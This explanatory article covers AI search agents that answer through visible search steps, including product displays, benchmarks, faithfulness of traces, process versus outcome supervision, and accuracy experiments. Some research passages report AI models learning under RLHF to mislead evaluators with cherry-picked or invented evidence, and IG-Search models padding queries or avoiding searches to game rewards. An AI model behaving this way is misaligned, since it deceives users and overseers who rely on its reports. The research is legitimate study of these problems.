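# AI answers built from visible search steps: accuracy, inspectability and use beyond search

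## How an AI system answers by searching in steps, and what the user sees

Some AI systems send a series of queries to a search tool, read the results and then write an answer, showing the user part of this work. OpenAI's deep research in ChatGPT, Google's Deep Research in Gemini and Anthropic's Research in Claude all work roughly this way. People claim that searching in steps makes answers more accurate and that showing the steps lets a user check them. These claims are independent, because a system could search well without showing its steps, or show every step and still give a wrong answer. It is also unclear how far either benefit extends to tasks other than search, such as mathematics or operating a computer, where there may be no document to check against.

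### Three ways to answer

The systems in question run on large language models, which can also answer with no search at all, from what they learned in training. This is closed-book answering. Write M for the model, q for the question and a for the answer:

a = M(q)

Retrieval-augmented answering adds text from outside the model to its input. In the simplest form, single-pass retrieval, a search tool R takes the question itself as its query and returns some documents k, and the model answers with both in front of it:

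k = R(q), then a = M(q, k)

Stepwise search runs several searches in sequence, and later queries can depend on earlier results. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the fixed, single-pass workflow as often insufficient for complex searches.

For example, a user might ask how old the architect of the Halden Library was when it opened. (The library, people and dates are fictional.) A closed-book model can only guess if the library's name wasn't in its training data. A single search on the whole question will probably find pages about the library, and one of them may name the architect, Ida Renn. The search is much less likely to find Renn's birth date, which nobody can look up before learning who the architect was. Researchers call this a multi-hop question because it requires several facts, and one is needed to search for the next.

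### The search loop

At step i of a stepwise search, the model takes in the question and everything so far, and writes a thought z and a query s. The search tool then returns documents k:

(zᵢ, sᵢ) = M(q, z₁, s₁, k₁, …, zᵢ₋₁, sᵢ₋₁, kᵢ₋₁)

kᵢ = R(sᵢ)

This repeats until the model writes an answer instead of a query, or until it hits a limit. In the version that Li and colleagues use, the model writes the query inside its thought, and the surrounding software picks it out, runs it and inserts the results before the model continues. Their experiments allowed at most five searches per question, each returning three documents. Commercial runs are far longer. The models covered in OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research* can take tens of minutes and draw on hundreds of sources.

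A search agent is a model that chooses its own queries, which pages to open and when to stop. WebGPT and ReAct were early examples. *A Survey of LLM-based Deep Search Agents* (Xi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) separates agents from older systems that also ran several searches but followed a fixed rule, such as searching once per sentence. It also distinguishes sequential search from parallel search, where the system splits the question into sub-queries at the start and sends them all at once. Parallel search is less adaptable because the system fixes its queries before reading anything.

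The formal descriptions of the loop contain some useful warnings for anyone who wants to read its steps as an explanation. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of reasoning agents, split each step into two probabilities:

P(thought, action | history) = P(thought | history) × P(action | history, thought)

The action depends on the history as well as the thought, so the formula allows a model to write a sensible thought and then act on something else in the history. Liu and colleagues also treat the thought as a plan that the model need not put into words. A trace (the record of a run, from the first query to the answer) is faithful if its steps produced the answer, rather than being a justification added to it. The loop makes faithful traces possible but doesn't guarantee them.

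Similarly, an agent may read more than it uses. In Xi and colleagues' scheme, the agent first collects observations, then selects the most relevant ones as evidence and writes the answer from them. It may therefore list forty pages visited but base its answer on only two.

Training doesn't necessarily close these gaps. Li and colleagues reward their agent only for the overlap between its final answer and the correct one, and the standard training method they start from gives equal credit to every word the agent wrote in a run. They point out that a run with a correct answer may contain wrong intermediate steps, and vice versa. This kind of reward pushes the agent towards steps that lead to correct answers, whether or not a person could follow them.

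### A run with one mistake in it

Here is how an agent might handle the Halden Library question. This run is invented too.

| Search | Thought | Query | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the name of the architect. | Halden Library architect | A local history page naming Ida Renn |
| 2 | Next, Renn's date of birth. | Ida Renn architect born | A biographical dictionary giving 14 October 1921 |
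| 3 | Next, the date the library opened. | Halden Library opening | A newspaper report giving 3 May 1968 |

The model then writes "1968 − 1921 = 47" and answers that Renn was 47, with a citation for each of the three facts. The right answer is 46, since in May 1968 Renn's birthday was still five months away.

All three citations support their claims. A source supports a claim if a reader can conclude the claim from it, and a reader can conclude from the three pages that Renn designed the library, that the birth date is 14 October 1921 and that the opening was on 3 May 1968. The mistake is in the subtraction, the only step not supported by a document.

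Whether a user could catch this depends on which layers of the run the product displays, and the layers have different authors.

The software around the model writes the action log, which lists the queries sent and the pages opened. When developers use OpenAI's research models in their own programs, OpenAI returns a list of the calls made to reach the answer. The list labels each web call as, for example, a search, open page or find in page, and includes any code the model ran. A log like this can show that an agent never looked up the opening date, or that it cited a page it never opened. The log of the Halden run shows no such problems, but it records only what the agent did, not how the model interpreted the results.

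A log can also start too late, after the user's question has been rewritten. OpenAI's guide to its older o3 and o4-mini research models describes how an intermediate model in ChatGPT clarifies the question and rewrites it as a longer prompt. The research model receives only the rewritten version, though these details may have changed since. If the rewrite had changed "when it opened" to "when it was finished", the answer could be wrong even if every later search was flawless.

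The retrieved text comes from whoever wrote the pages, and a search tool selects which pages or passages the model receives. Comparing this text with the answer exposes misreadings, such as a model mistaking the date a foundation stone was laid for the opening date. The text also lets the reader judge the source itself. A biographical dictionary can have the wrong year, and checking the agent's behaviour won't reveal that error. A link is less useful than the text the model received, because the page may have changed since.

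Only the stated reasoning, where the model writes out its thinking, contains the faulty line. A reader who sees "1968 − 1921 = 47" next to the two full dates has a fair chance of noticing that the subtraction ignores the birthday. But the line may not be faithful, because the model wrote it and may have reached 47 in some other way before adding the subtraction. This hardly matters for catching the mistake, since the subtraction gives the wrong age whether or not the model used it. It matters a great deal to someone who wants to know why the system went wrong or whether it will do so again.

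Citations can come partly from the model and partly from software. In some systems the model writes them as ordinary text and can get them wrong, even citing a passage that doesn't exist. Software can prevent that last error. With the citations feature that Anthropic offers developers, software extracts the quoted passage from the supplied documents, so the passage always exists, though it may not support the sentence it is attached to. In the Halden run, all three citations would pass an audit. They still make the mistake easy to find because they include both dates, so a reader can redo the calculation and get 46 without seeing the model's reasoning.

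Finally, the user may see a summary written after the run, possibly by a second model working from the first model's reasoning. For the Halden run it might read, "Identified the architect, found the birth and opening dates, and worked out the age." This is true but leaves out the error. A summary can help a reader see which route the agent took and whether it considered the right things, but it is a poor place to look for a mistake in a single line, because the summariser may omit that line.

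### What the products showed in late 2026

The companies' documentation is fairly open about plans, sources and citations, and much more restrictive about reasoning.

ChatGPT is the best documented. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, a help page current in November 2026, the system first proposes a research plan that the user can edit. The user can then follow progress live and interrupt to change the focus or the permitted sources. The finished report comes with citations or source links, a list of the sources used and an activity history of the research. In the terms above, the user sees a plan, some form of action log, and citations. OpenAI does not specify on that page whether the activity history includes any of the model's reasoning, or in what form.

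OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning of its models through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to access them. Developers can get a summary of the reasoning, but only if they ask for one.

Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, as it stood in January 2026, similarly describes an editable plan and then a report, with no display of reasoning in between. In March 2025, *6 tips to get the most out of Gemini Deep Research* (McHugh-Johnson, 2025), a post on Google's company blog, described two views: "Sites browsed", which only listed websites, and "Show thinking", which added the steps the model was taking. The display may well have changed since. Developers who use the *Gemini Deep Research agent* can ask to review the plan before the search starts and can switch on summaries of the agent's thinking. According to Google's guide to the Gemini API, the system outputs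 only a summary of the model's thoughts. The newer interface described in Google's *Gemini thinking* shows thought steps in order alongside the model's calls to outside tools, which helps in matching reasons to actions, but the summary in a given step may be empty.

Anthropic's *When should I use web search, extended thinking, and Research?* recommends plain web search for factual questions that need one or two tool calls. The Research feature is for longer jobs. According to Anthropic's *Use research on Claude*, it conducts multiple searches that build on each other and returns an answer with citations. That page doesn't describe which intermediate steps the user sees. Anthropic's *Using extended thinking*, written when Claude 4 models were current, describes an expandable "Thinking" section above the reply that contains a summary of the reasoning. The display sometimes breaks off early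 because Anthropic's safety systems have flagged the content as risky.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer guide that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, gives the fullest account of such summaries. Developers never receive the raw reasoning. A different model summarizes it, and the model doing the thinking doesn't see the summary. On the newer models, the summary is off until the developer requests it. Asking several of these models to write out their internal reasoning in the reply may result in a refusal. These settings are for developers, and Anthropic notes that usage differs by product, so they don't establish what a user of the Claude app sees.

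The companies give only brief reasons for withholding the raw text. Anthropic mentions preventing misuse. OpenAI mentions safeguards against distillation (training a rival model on another model's output), but only when explaining why it sometimes deletes stored reasoning from a conversation. By contrast, a user in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, wrote that the company's downloadable gpt-oss model gives full access to its reasoning text. A forum post is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible because anyone who runs a model on their own machine can read whatever it writes.

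The companies' own examples suggest that the amount of detail lost in a summary varies a lot. Anthropic's example asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary keeps every line of the division. A summariser that worked like that on the Halden run would preserve the bad subtraction. OpenAI's example is about the capital of France, and most of its summary concerns tone, such as keeping the reply brief and perhaps hinting at the city's charm. Google and Anthropic both recommend reading the summaries to see how the model reached its conclusion, and Anthropic adds that this can be valuable for verification. Summaries can help a user spot a problem with the overall approach. But if the error is in one line of arithmetic, the user depends on the summarising model to have kept that line and has no raw text to compare the summary with, so it is safer to check the cited dates.

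### The test sets

Researchers usually measure these systems on fixed sets of questions with known answers, and four such sets come up repeatedly.

HotpotQA is a 2018 dataset of multi-hop questions based on Wikipedia articles. Answering one typically requires facts from two articles, just as the Halden question requires facts from three pages. The dataset includes labels for the sentences that contain those facts.

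FEVER is a fact-checking dataset, also built on Wikipedia. The system receives a short claim and has to decide whether Wikipedia supports it, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information to tell.

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, is much harder. Its questions have short answers that are difficult to find on the open web but easy to confirm once found. Two systems may have access to different pages during the test because the web changes and search engines differ. A difference in their scores can therefore come from the search tool as much as from the model.

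BrowseComp-Plus deals with that problem by taking questions from BrowseComp, replacing the live web with a fixed document collection, and marking the documents that contain the evidence. A researcher can then change the search tool while keeping the model and documents the same, or check whether an agent that answered wrongly ever retrieved the evidence it needed.

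## The arguments for visible steps and what they assume

The three main arguments for having an AI system search in visible steps are that the system finds better answers, that people can check those answers more easily, and that developers can train the system on its steps instead of only on its results.

### Accuracy: later searches can use earlier results

The accuracy argument goes like this:

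1. Some questions depend on a fact that isn't in the question, and you need that fact to write the next query.
2. An early search can find it.
3. The agent reads the result correctly and puts the fact into its next query.
4. That query turns up documents that a search on the original question would have missed, and the agent bases its answer on them.

In the Halden Library example, the missing fact is Ida Renn's name. The first premise is true of multi-hop questions by definition but false of many ordinary questions, such as what the capital of France is, where a second search adds nothing.

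The last premise can fail even when the agent searches well, because the agent may not use the good evidence it finds. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, gives each task two chains of records that lead to the same correct answer, though no single document states it. It then adds one plausible document that directly states a wrong answer. Agents sometimes find the correct records and still give the wrong answer.

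### How errors compound

More steps also mean more chances to go wrong. Suppose an answer needs n steps, all of them have to be right, and the agent gets each one right with probability p, whatever happened at the others. Then

P(all n steps right) = pⁿ

If an agent takes five steps and each is 95% reliable, it gets about 77% of answers right (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). If a checker catches half the errors and the agent corrects them before moving on, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the agent gets about 88% of answers right (0.975⁵ ≈ 0.88).

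The gain is larger on longer tasks. At twenty steps, the same checker raises the success rate from 36% to 60%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that an agent's success rate falls to s after roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% success rate, that is about 14 steps at 95% reliability and 27 at 97.5%, so halving the errors roughly doubles the length of task the agent can manage.

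*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding the textbook picture. There are good reasons to doubt that picture, but they don't all support the same conclusion.

Some errors lower accuracy more than the formula suggests. If the first search names the wrong architect, the agent can look up that person's birth date correctly and still give the wrong answer. Errors can also make new errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. When the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later ones. A turn counted as correct if the model added properly to whatever total it already had, so these mistakes weren't just the old error carrying over. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before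 answering did not.

Other kinds of dependence help the agent catch errors. If the wrong architect was born in 1961, the agent would calculate that a seven-year-old designed the library, which is a strong hint to go back and check. Accuracy can also be higher than the simple formula gives when questions differ in difficulty. An agent that is 100% reliable per step on half its questions and 90% on the other half averages 95%, but it gets 80% of five-step questions and 56% of twenty-step questions right. The simple formula gives 77% and 36%.

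In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 subtasks, which the models completed by sending requests to simulated online services. On the longest chains, the pass rate was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the pass rates for the separate subtasks. The test's design may explain some of this gap. Few subtasks depended on each other, and a typical successful run on a 20-subtask chain needed only 14 calls, so the models probably didn't have to get 20 things right. The errors were also concentrated at the end of the runs. On chains that at least one model passed, 77% of failing runs had done the work correctly and went wrong only in delivering the final answer.

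The assumption that half the errors get caught is just as uncertain. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These figures don't give us a catch rate, because the sample includes only failed runs, and a run where an agent caught its mistake and recovered would probably have succeeded. But they show that a trace can contain the evidence needed to fix an error without anyone using it. I would therefore treat the 88% in the five-step example as an illustration of how much checking could help, not as a forecast.

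### Checking: support is easier to judge than truth

The checking argument is about the person who reads the answer, or the rater a developer pays to score it:

1. It is easier to judge whether a source supports a claim than whether the claim is true.
2. The agent supplies the sources, so the reader doesn't have to find them.
3. The reader actually looks at them.
4. A claim that the sources support is probably true.

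Nakano, Hilton and colleagues argue for the first two premises in *WebGPT*. Human raters judged WebGPT's answers during training, and the model had to collect references to make their job easier. The paper lists three benefits. Feedback is more accurate, because a claim on its own may be technical, subjective or vague, and raters find it much easier to compare a claim with a passage. Feedback is also less noisy, because developers can write a clear procedure for judging whether a passage supports a claim, so raters agree more often and the developers need less data. Finally, the answers are more transparent, because anyone can inspect the whole browsing process and users can follow up the sources themselves.

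Nakano and colleagues also warn that references fall far short of a complete solution. Their training gave the model an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters would find convincing, even if those references misrepresented the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of something and make a wish, WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true. They expected the problem to worsen with more capable models and more subjective questions, and suggested training models to find evidence both for and against a claim. They also worried that citations make an answer look more authoritative, which could lead users to rely on it too much.

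An agent can end up with one-sided evidence even if nothing in its training rewards persuasion. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an early document on one side of a question can lead an agent to send similar queries, open more documents that agree and stop before it finds any that don't. This can happen because later searches depend on earlier results, and the accuracy argument relies on that same dependence.

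Xiao and colleagues tested this on questions from systematic reviews, using two open models. They changed only the order of the studies, listing either the supporting or the opposing ones first. Each study had a score from −1 to 1 for the direction of its evidence. The average score of the studies the agents read differed by about 0.24 between the two orders. An agent could cite every study accurately in both cases and still lean towards different conclusions.

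The checking argument is therefore strongest for narrow facts such as Renn's date of birth, which one good source can settle. If the question is whether a treatment works, the reader also needs to know what the agent left out. Citations can't show that, but an action log helps a little because the reader can see whether the agent ever searched for opposing evidence.

### Training: rewarding steps instead of results

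Developers can train a system by scoring its final results (outcome supervision) or its individual steps (process supervision). Stuhlmüller and Byun argue for process supervision in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay from Ought, the organisation that started the AI research assistant Elicit.

The argument starts from the fact that training strengthens whatever earns a high score. For many important tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead, nobody can measure the real result in time to train on it. Developers must use a stand-in, such as a rater's approval, and a capable enough system will learn to do well on the stand-in whether or not its answers are good. But people can often judge whether a step makes sense without waiting for the result. Ought's example is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying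 it. If developers reward sensible steps, the system has no outcome measure to game.

The worry about stand-ins is realistic. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to argue for its answers to questions about a long passage. The training reward imitated human evaluations. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the model was right, with the passage available to them. After training, they approved more of its answers, but its accuracy barely improved. When it was wrong, they accepted its answer 65% of the time, up from 41% before training. The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, among other tricks. This is also a problem for the checking argument, since evaluators who were short of time were misled even with the source at hand.

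A system can show its steps without having been trained on them. Ought places WebGPT somewhere between process-based and outcome-based systems. A fully process-based version would use human examples or feedback to learn each part of the job separately, including writing queries and extracting passages. WebGPT instead learned whichever queries led to highly rated answers. Li and colleagues trained their agent only on final answers, so it is closer to the outcome-based end.

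### What process supervision can and cannot secure

Process supervision can remove an AI assistant's incentive to change what its users want. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an assistant trained to maximise users' overall satisfaction, which might learn to nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, and later events don't change those ratings, the assistant gets no extra reward for the nudge.

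Process supervision can't guarantee a faithful trace. The model produces each step through hidden processing, so process supervision is in a sense outcome supervision applied to smaller outcomes. The judge also rewards steps that look good, and a system can learn to make them look better than they are. Proponents hope that a single step leaves less room for this than a whole answer does.

Judging steps in isolation also limits what an agent learns to do. An agent that has read forty pages may have good reasons to search an obscure newspaper archive, but a judge who sees only that query may find it odd and mark it down. The judge could read the forty pages too, but then checking the step would take nearly as long as doing the work. An agent trained by a judge who sees only the query will learn to avoid moves that are hard to justify briefly, including some of the best ones.

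One worry is that outcome-trained systems will perform better than process-based ones. Ought concedes that end-to-end training can almost always improve a system on any one measure, though it makes the separate parts harder to interpret. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems had already replaced more structured ones. One reader of Ought's essay replied that anybody running a process-based system would face strong pressure to optimise it for results. Another doubted that complex process-based systems are easier to make safe, and suggested that people might do better to spend their limited time on specifying the outcome well.

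### Evidence on steps versus outcomes

The early evidence comes from mathematics. Uesato and colleagues compared models trained on final answers (outcome training) with models trained to imitate human solutions (process training) on school word problems. Their final answers were wrong about equally often, 23.5% of the time with outcome training and 22.3% with process training. But among solutions with a correct final answer, 19.8% contained a faulty step with outcome training, compared with 11.4% with process training, though both figures are rough. One solution included the statement "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right number. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) reported a clearer advantage on harder problems, where models trained on step labels were significantly better at picking out correct solutions than models trained on outcomes.

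In search, the results are more mixed. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared one outcome-only method with three that give credit to individual steps. The outcome-only method had the highest average accuracy in three of five settings. However, the step scores were automatic. One method, for example, scored a search by how much it raised the model's probability of giving the correct answer. No one judged whether the steps were sensible, so the result is little evidence for or against Ought's proposal.

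Other researchers still see a use for step scores in search. *ARBOR* (2026) points out that if every attempt at a question gets the same final score, training on final scores alone makes no use of the differences between the attempts. *OASES* (2026) warns that step scores can drift from the real goal, and that a fixed judge becomes outdated as the agent changes. Its method, which retrains the judge alongside the agent, beat strong alternatives on five multi-hop test sets.

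A theoretical result also favours learning from outcomes. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from total scores is statistically no harder than learning from step scores, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. The proof assumes that the training data covers the situations the trained system will meet, and that the total is the sum of the true step scores. Ought's concern, however, is about final scores that are wrong or easy to game.

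Outcome training seems to teach a model more about steps when steps and outcomes are closely linked. Uesato and colleagues note that in mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers indirectly rewards right steps, but they expected this to hold less well outside mathematics. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that check other models' reasoning. Training them only to predict the outcome can teach them to track the steps, but the effect weakens if the steps only loosely determine the outcome or if the checker can predict it some other way.

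Search agents can often guess the right answer. Zhao and colleagues found that 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions had supporting documents missing from the collection the agent searched. The outcome-trained agent still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once. For 866 of them, nearly 10% of the training set, some attempts succeeded and others failed. Training favoured the successful attempts, even though they may have been lucky guesses from memory.

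### Four conditions for other tasks

It remains an open question, as *FindTheFlaws* (2025) notes, whether process supervision carries over from mathematics to fields such as medicine and law. The same question applies to the other benefits of visible steps. The following test is this reference's own, and no experiment has validated it as a whole. The benefits should carry over to another task to the extent that it meets four conditions:

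1. The task divides into steps. Someone can say what each step should produce, and later steps can build on earlier ones. The accuracy argument depends mostly on this condition.

2. Each step leaves a record that the model did not write. In search, this means the action log and the text of the pages. Without such a record, a checker has only the model's own account of what it did. The subtraction in the Halden run fails this condition.

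3. Checking a step costs less than redoing it. Finding Renn's date of birth took two searches, but confirming it takes one line of a biographical dictionary. If a checker has to repeat the work, seeing the steps saves no effort.

4. The steps determine the result, so that someone who has confirmed all of them can conclude that the result is right. This fails if the model answered from memory and the searches made no difference. It also fails if every search was accurate but the evidence was one-sided, which means that search itself meets the condition for the Halden question but may not for a question about whether a treatment works.

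## Accuracy when a model searches in steps, once, or not at all

To measure what stepwise search adds to accuracy, a researcher needs to compare three versions of one system: one that answers without searching, one that searches once and one that searches in steps. Ideally, the model, its training, the documents and the amount of text read stay the same. Few experiments meet these conditions. Many compare a trained search agent with an untrained model, or let the agent read several times as much text, so part of the gain comes from the training or the extra reading.

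None of the experiments in this section vary whether anyone sees the search steps. The researchers score the answer, and an agent would send the same queries and write the same answer if the software hid its log. The results are therefore evidence about whether searching in steps makes answers more accurate, but not about whether seeing the steps helps people check an answer.

### WebGPT

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was a version of GPT-3 that could use a text-only web browser. At each turn, the model received a written summary of its current state, including the question, its past actions, the passages it had saved and part of the current page. This summary was its only memory of earlier turns. The model replied with a single command, which could search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, or quote a passage and save it as a reference. Once the model stopped browsing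 or reached its limit (100 actions in the tests), it wrote an answer from the question and the saved passages.

GPT-3 couldn't produce commands in the right format, so Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser and trained the model to imitate them. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which people chose between two of the model's answers, and used most of these to train a second model to predict people's choices. The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and submitted the one that the second model scored highest.

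Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. These results were impressive for 2021, but they are weak evidence for the value of searching, because the demonstrators had searched with the same browser and the Reddit volunteers may have put little effort into their answers.

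The results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, are more informative because they compare WebGPT with ordinary GPT-3. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. Every size of WebGPT beat every size of GPT-3 on both measures. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of search, because WebGPT had also learned from human demonstrations and could pick the best of 64 attempts. Picking alone made a large difference on the Reddit questions, where 68% of the time raters preferred the best-of-64 answer to a single answer from the same model.

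Nakano and colleagues also did not directly test whether search reduced hallucination (statements that sound plausible but are made up), because raters found subtle cases hard to spot. They thought it probably did, since earlier work had found that retrieval reduces hallucination and WebGPT was about as factually accurate as the demonstrators. The remaining hallucinations mostly came from paraphrasing or combining sources badly.

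### Searching between thoughts

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, got PaLM-540B, a large Google model, to search with almost no training, using six worked examples for HotpotQA and three for FEVER. Each example alternated between a thought, an action and an observation, which is whatever the action returned. The model continued this pattern on new questions. Its deliberately weak search tool returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page if the model gave the page's exact name, and otherwise suggested similar names. A second command found the next sentence on the page containing a given phrase.

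The HotpotQA scores below use exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it has the same wording as the reference answer. The FEVER scores are the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Written reasoning, no search | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Written reasoning, no search, majority of 21 attempts | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Search without thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
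| ReAct (search with thoughts) | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct first, majority vote if it doesn't finish | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote first, ReAct if attempts disagree | 34.2 | 64.6 |

ReAct scored 4.6 points higher than reasoning from memory on FEVER but slightly lower on HotpotQA, even though HotpotQA's multi-hop questions ought to suit stepwise search. To find out why, Yao and colleagues read 200 runs, half of them with correct answers. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without search and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of those without search. In 23% of ReAct's failures, the search returned nothing useful. Sometimes the model got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

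The best results came from combining search with answers from memory. In one version, the model first answered the question many times from memory, and searched only if no answer won at least half the votes. Disagreement between attempts is a sign that the model doesn't know the answer, so this rule reserves searching for the questions that need it. On FEVER, this version scored 4.2 points more than the majority vote alone. On HotpotQA, searching first and then turning to memory worked best, with a gain of 1.7 points.

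In the table, searching with thoughts also beat searching without them by about two points on each test. The gain comes from the model writing its thoughts, whether or not a user reads them. A product could therefore keep the whole gain and hide the text, as several of the products described earlier do with their raw reasoning.

*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) is the cleanest of the early comparisons. Its method, IRCoT, starts with an ordinary search on the question. The model writes one sentence of reasoning, the software uses that sentence as the next query, and the model reads the new paragraphs before writing another sentence. These steps repeat until the model states an answer or has written eight sentences. The model then answers the question from scratch, using all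 the paragraphs collected.

One example question is which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was made in. The ride's Wikipedia page doesn't give the country, but the model can write that the manufacturer was Mack Rides, and a search using that sentence finds the country.

Trivedi and colleagues tested the same models with no search, one search and interleaved search (IRCoT). Both search methods used the same search tool and could pass at most 15 paragraphs to the model, so IRCoT couldn't do better just by giving it more to read. With GPT-3, IRCoT increased recall (the share of the needed paragraphs that the search found) by 11 to 23 points over a single search on four multi-hop datasets. On three of them, it also raised the answers' F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, by 7 to 13 points.

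On the fourth dataset, IIRC, retrieval recall rose by 21 points but the answers didn't improve. GPT-3 did about as well on IIRC without search, so the researchers suspect that the model already contained the relevant facts.

In a manual check of the reasoning on 40 questions from each dataset, IRCoT produced half as many answers with a false statement in their reasoning as a single search did on HotpotQA, and 40% fewer on another dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA. Such false statements can mislead someone reading the trace even when the final answer is right. However, IRCoT needs a separate call to the model for every sentence of reasoning.

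### Training a model to search

Prompting a model to search in steps doesn't reliably make it more accurate than a single search. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Averaged over seven datasets, a single search scored 0.304 in exact match, while two methods that prompt the model to search in steps, IRCoT and Search-o1, scored 0.239 and 0.206. They instead trained the model to search by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earns a reward.

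It works like this:

1. The model works through a question in the search loop described earlier, and receives three passages for each query.
2. When the model gives its final answer, a program compares it with the correct one. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The training algorithm changes the model so that the words it wrote in successful runs become more likely, including the words of its queries.

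In symbols, training looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a question, y is the run the model produces and r is the reward. KL measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point π₀, and β sets how heavily to penalise that drift.

One common algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each question several times and compares the attempts with one another. The credit for attempt i is its advantage:

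Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

If two of five attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.2 and each wrong one about −0.8. If all five are wrong, every advantage is about zero and the model learns almost nothing.

Much of the text in a search run comes from retrieved documents rather than the model, so it makes no sense to reward or penalize the model for it. Jin and colleagues excluded this text from the training update, which raised the average score from 0.343 to 0.431. The model searched more often as training went on, though nobody had shown it examples of when to search. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar method, also with no examples of reasoning to imitate.

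These are the average scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Version | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 0.181 |
| Trained by reinforcement to reason, no search | 0.276 |
| Single search, no training | 0.304 |
| Search-R1 (trained to search in steps) | 0.431 |

Search-R1 beat the single search by 12.7 points. Its lead averaged 8 points on the three single-hop datasets, whose questions need only one fact, and 16 points on the four multi-hop ones. A larger lead on multi-hop questions is expected if the benefit comes from using early results to write later queries.

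The 12.7-point gap probably still overstates the benefit of stepwise search. Search-R1 was trained on this kind of question, while the single-search version had no training, and training without any search raised the closed-book score by nearly 10 points. Search-R1 also received three new passages with every search, while the single-search version received only three in total. The comparison doesn't include a model trained to answer from one large batch of passages, which would be a fairer test. The results are stronger evidence for searching at all, because when both versions were trained with reinforcement learning, the one that could search scored 15.5 points higher.

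### Rewarding each search

To tell good searches from bad ones within a run, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, added a reward for each search. They measured how much the retrieved documents raised the model's probability of giving the correct answer a*, compared with random documents from other questions:

IGₜ = log P(a* | documents found at step t) − average of log P(a* | random documents)

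The researchers average over three random sets and adjust for the length of the answer. One of their questions is who the father of the "father of modern experimental psychology" was. A search found a page saying that the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt was the son of Maximilian Wundt. The log probability of the right answer was −1.82 with that page and −3.54 with random ones, so the search scored 1.72. A search for the capital of France scored only 0.13, because the model could already answer without it.

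The measure can give a sensible search a misleading negative score. A search for the year the Eiffel Tower was completed scored −0.24 because the page also mentioned 1887, which lowered the model's confidence in 1889. Liang and colleagues ignored scores this close to zero.

With a three-billion-parameter model, their agent averaged 0.430 over the same seven datasets, compared with 0.270 for a single search. Only 2.7 points of that 16-point lead came from the reward for individual searches, since the same system without it scored 0.403. The rest of the lead has the same problem as Search-R1's, because the single-search version was not trained. Zhao and colleagues' mixed results, described earlier, are another reason not to assume that step rewards always help.

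The experiment also shows how a reward can distort the steps a user later sees. When the researchers stopped adjusting the reward for query length, the model learned to pad its queries because longer ones earned more reward. When they applied the full penalty for bad searches, the model began to avoid searching. A user reading such a trace might look for a reason behind the long query or the missing search, when the model had only learned behavior that increased its reward during training.

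### How many searches are enough

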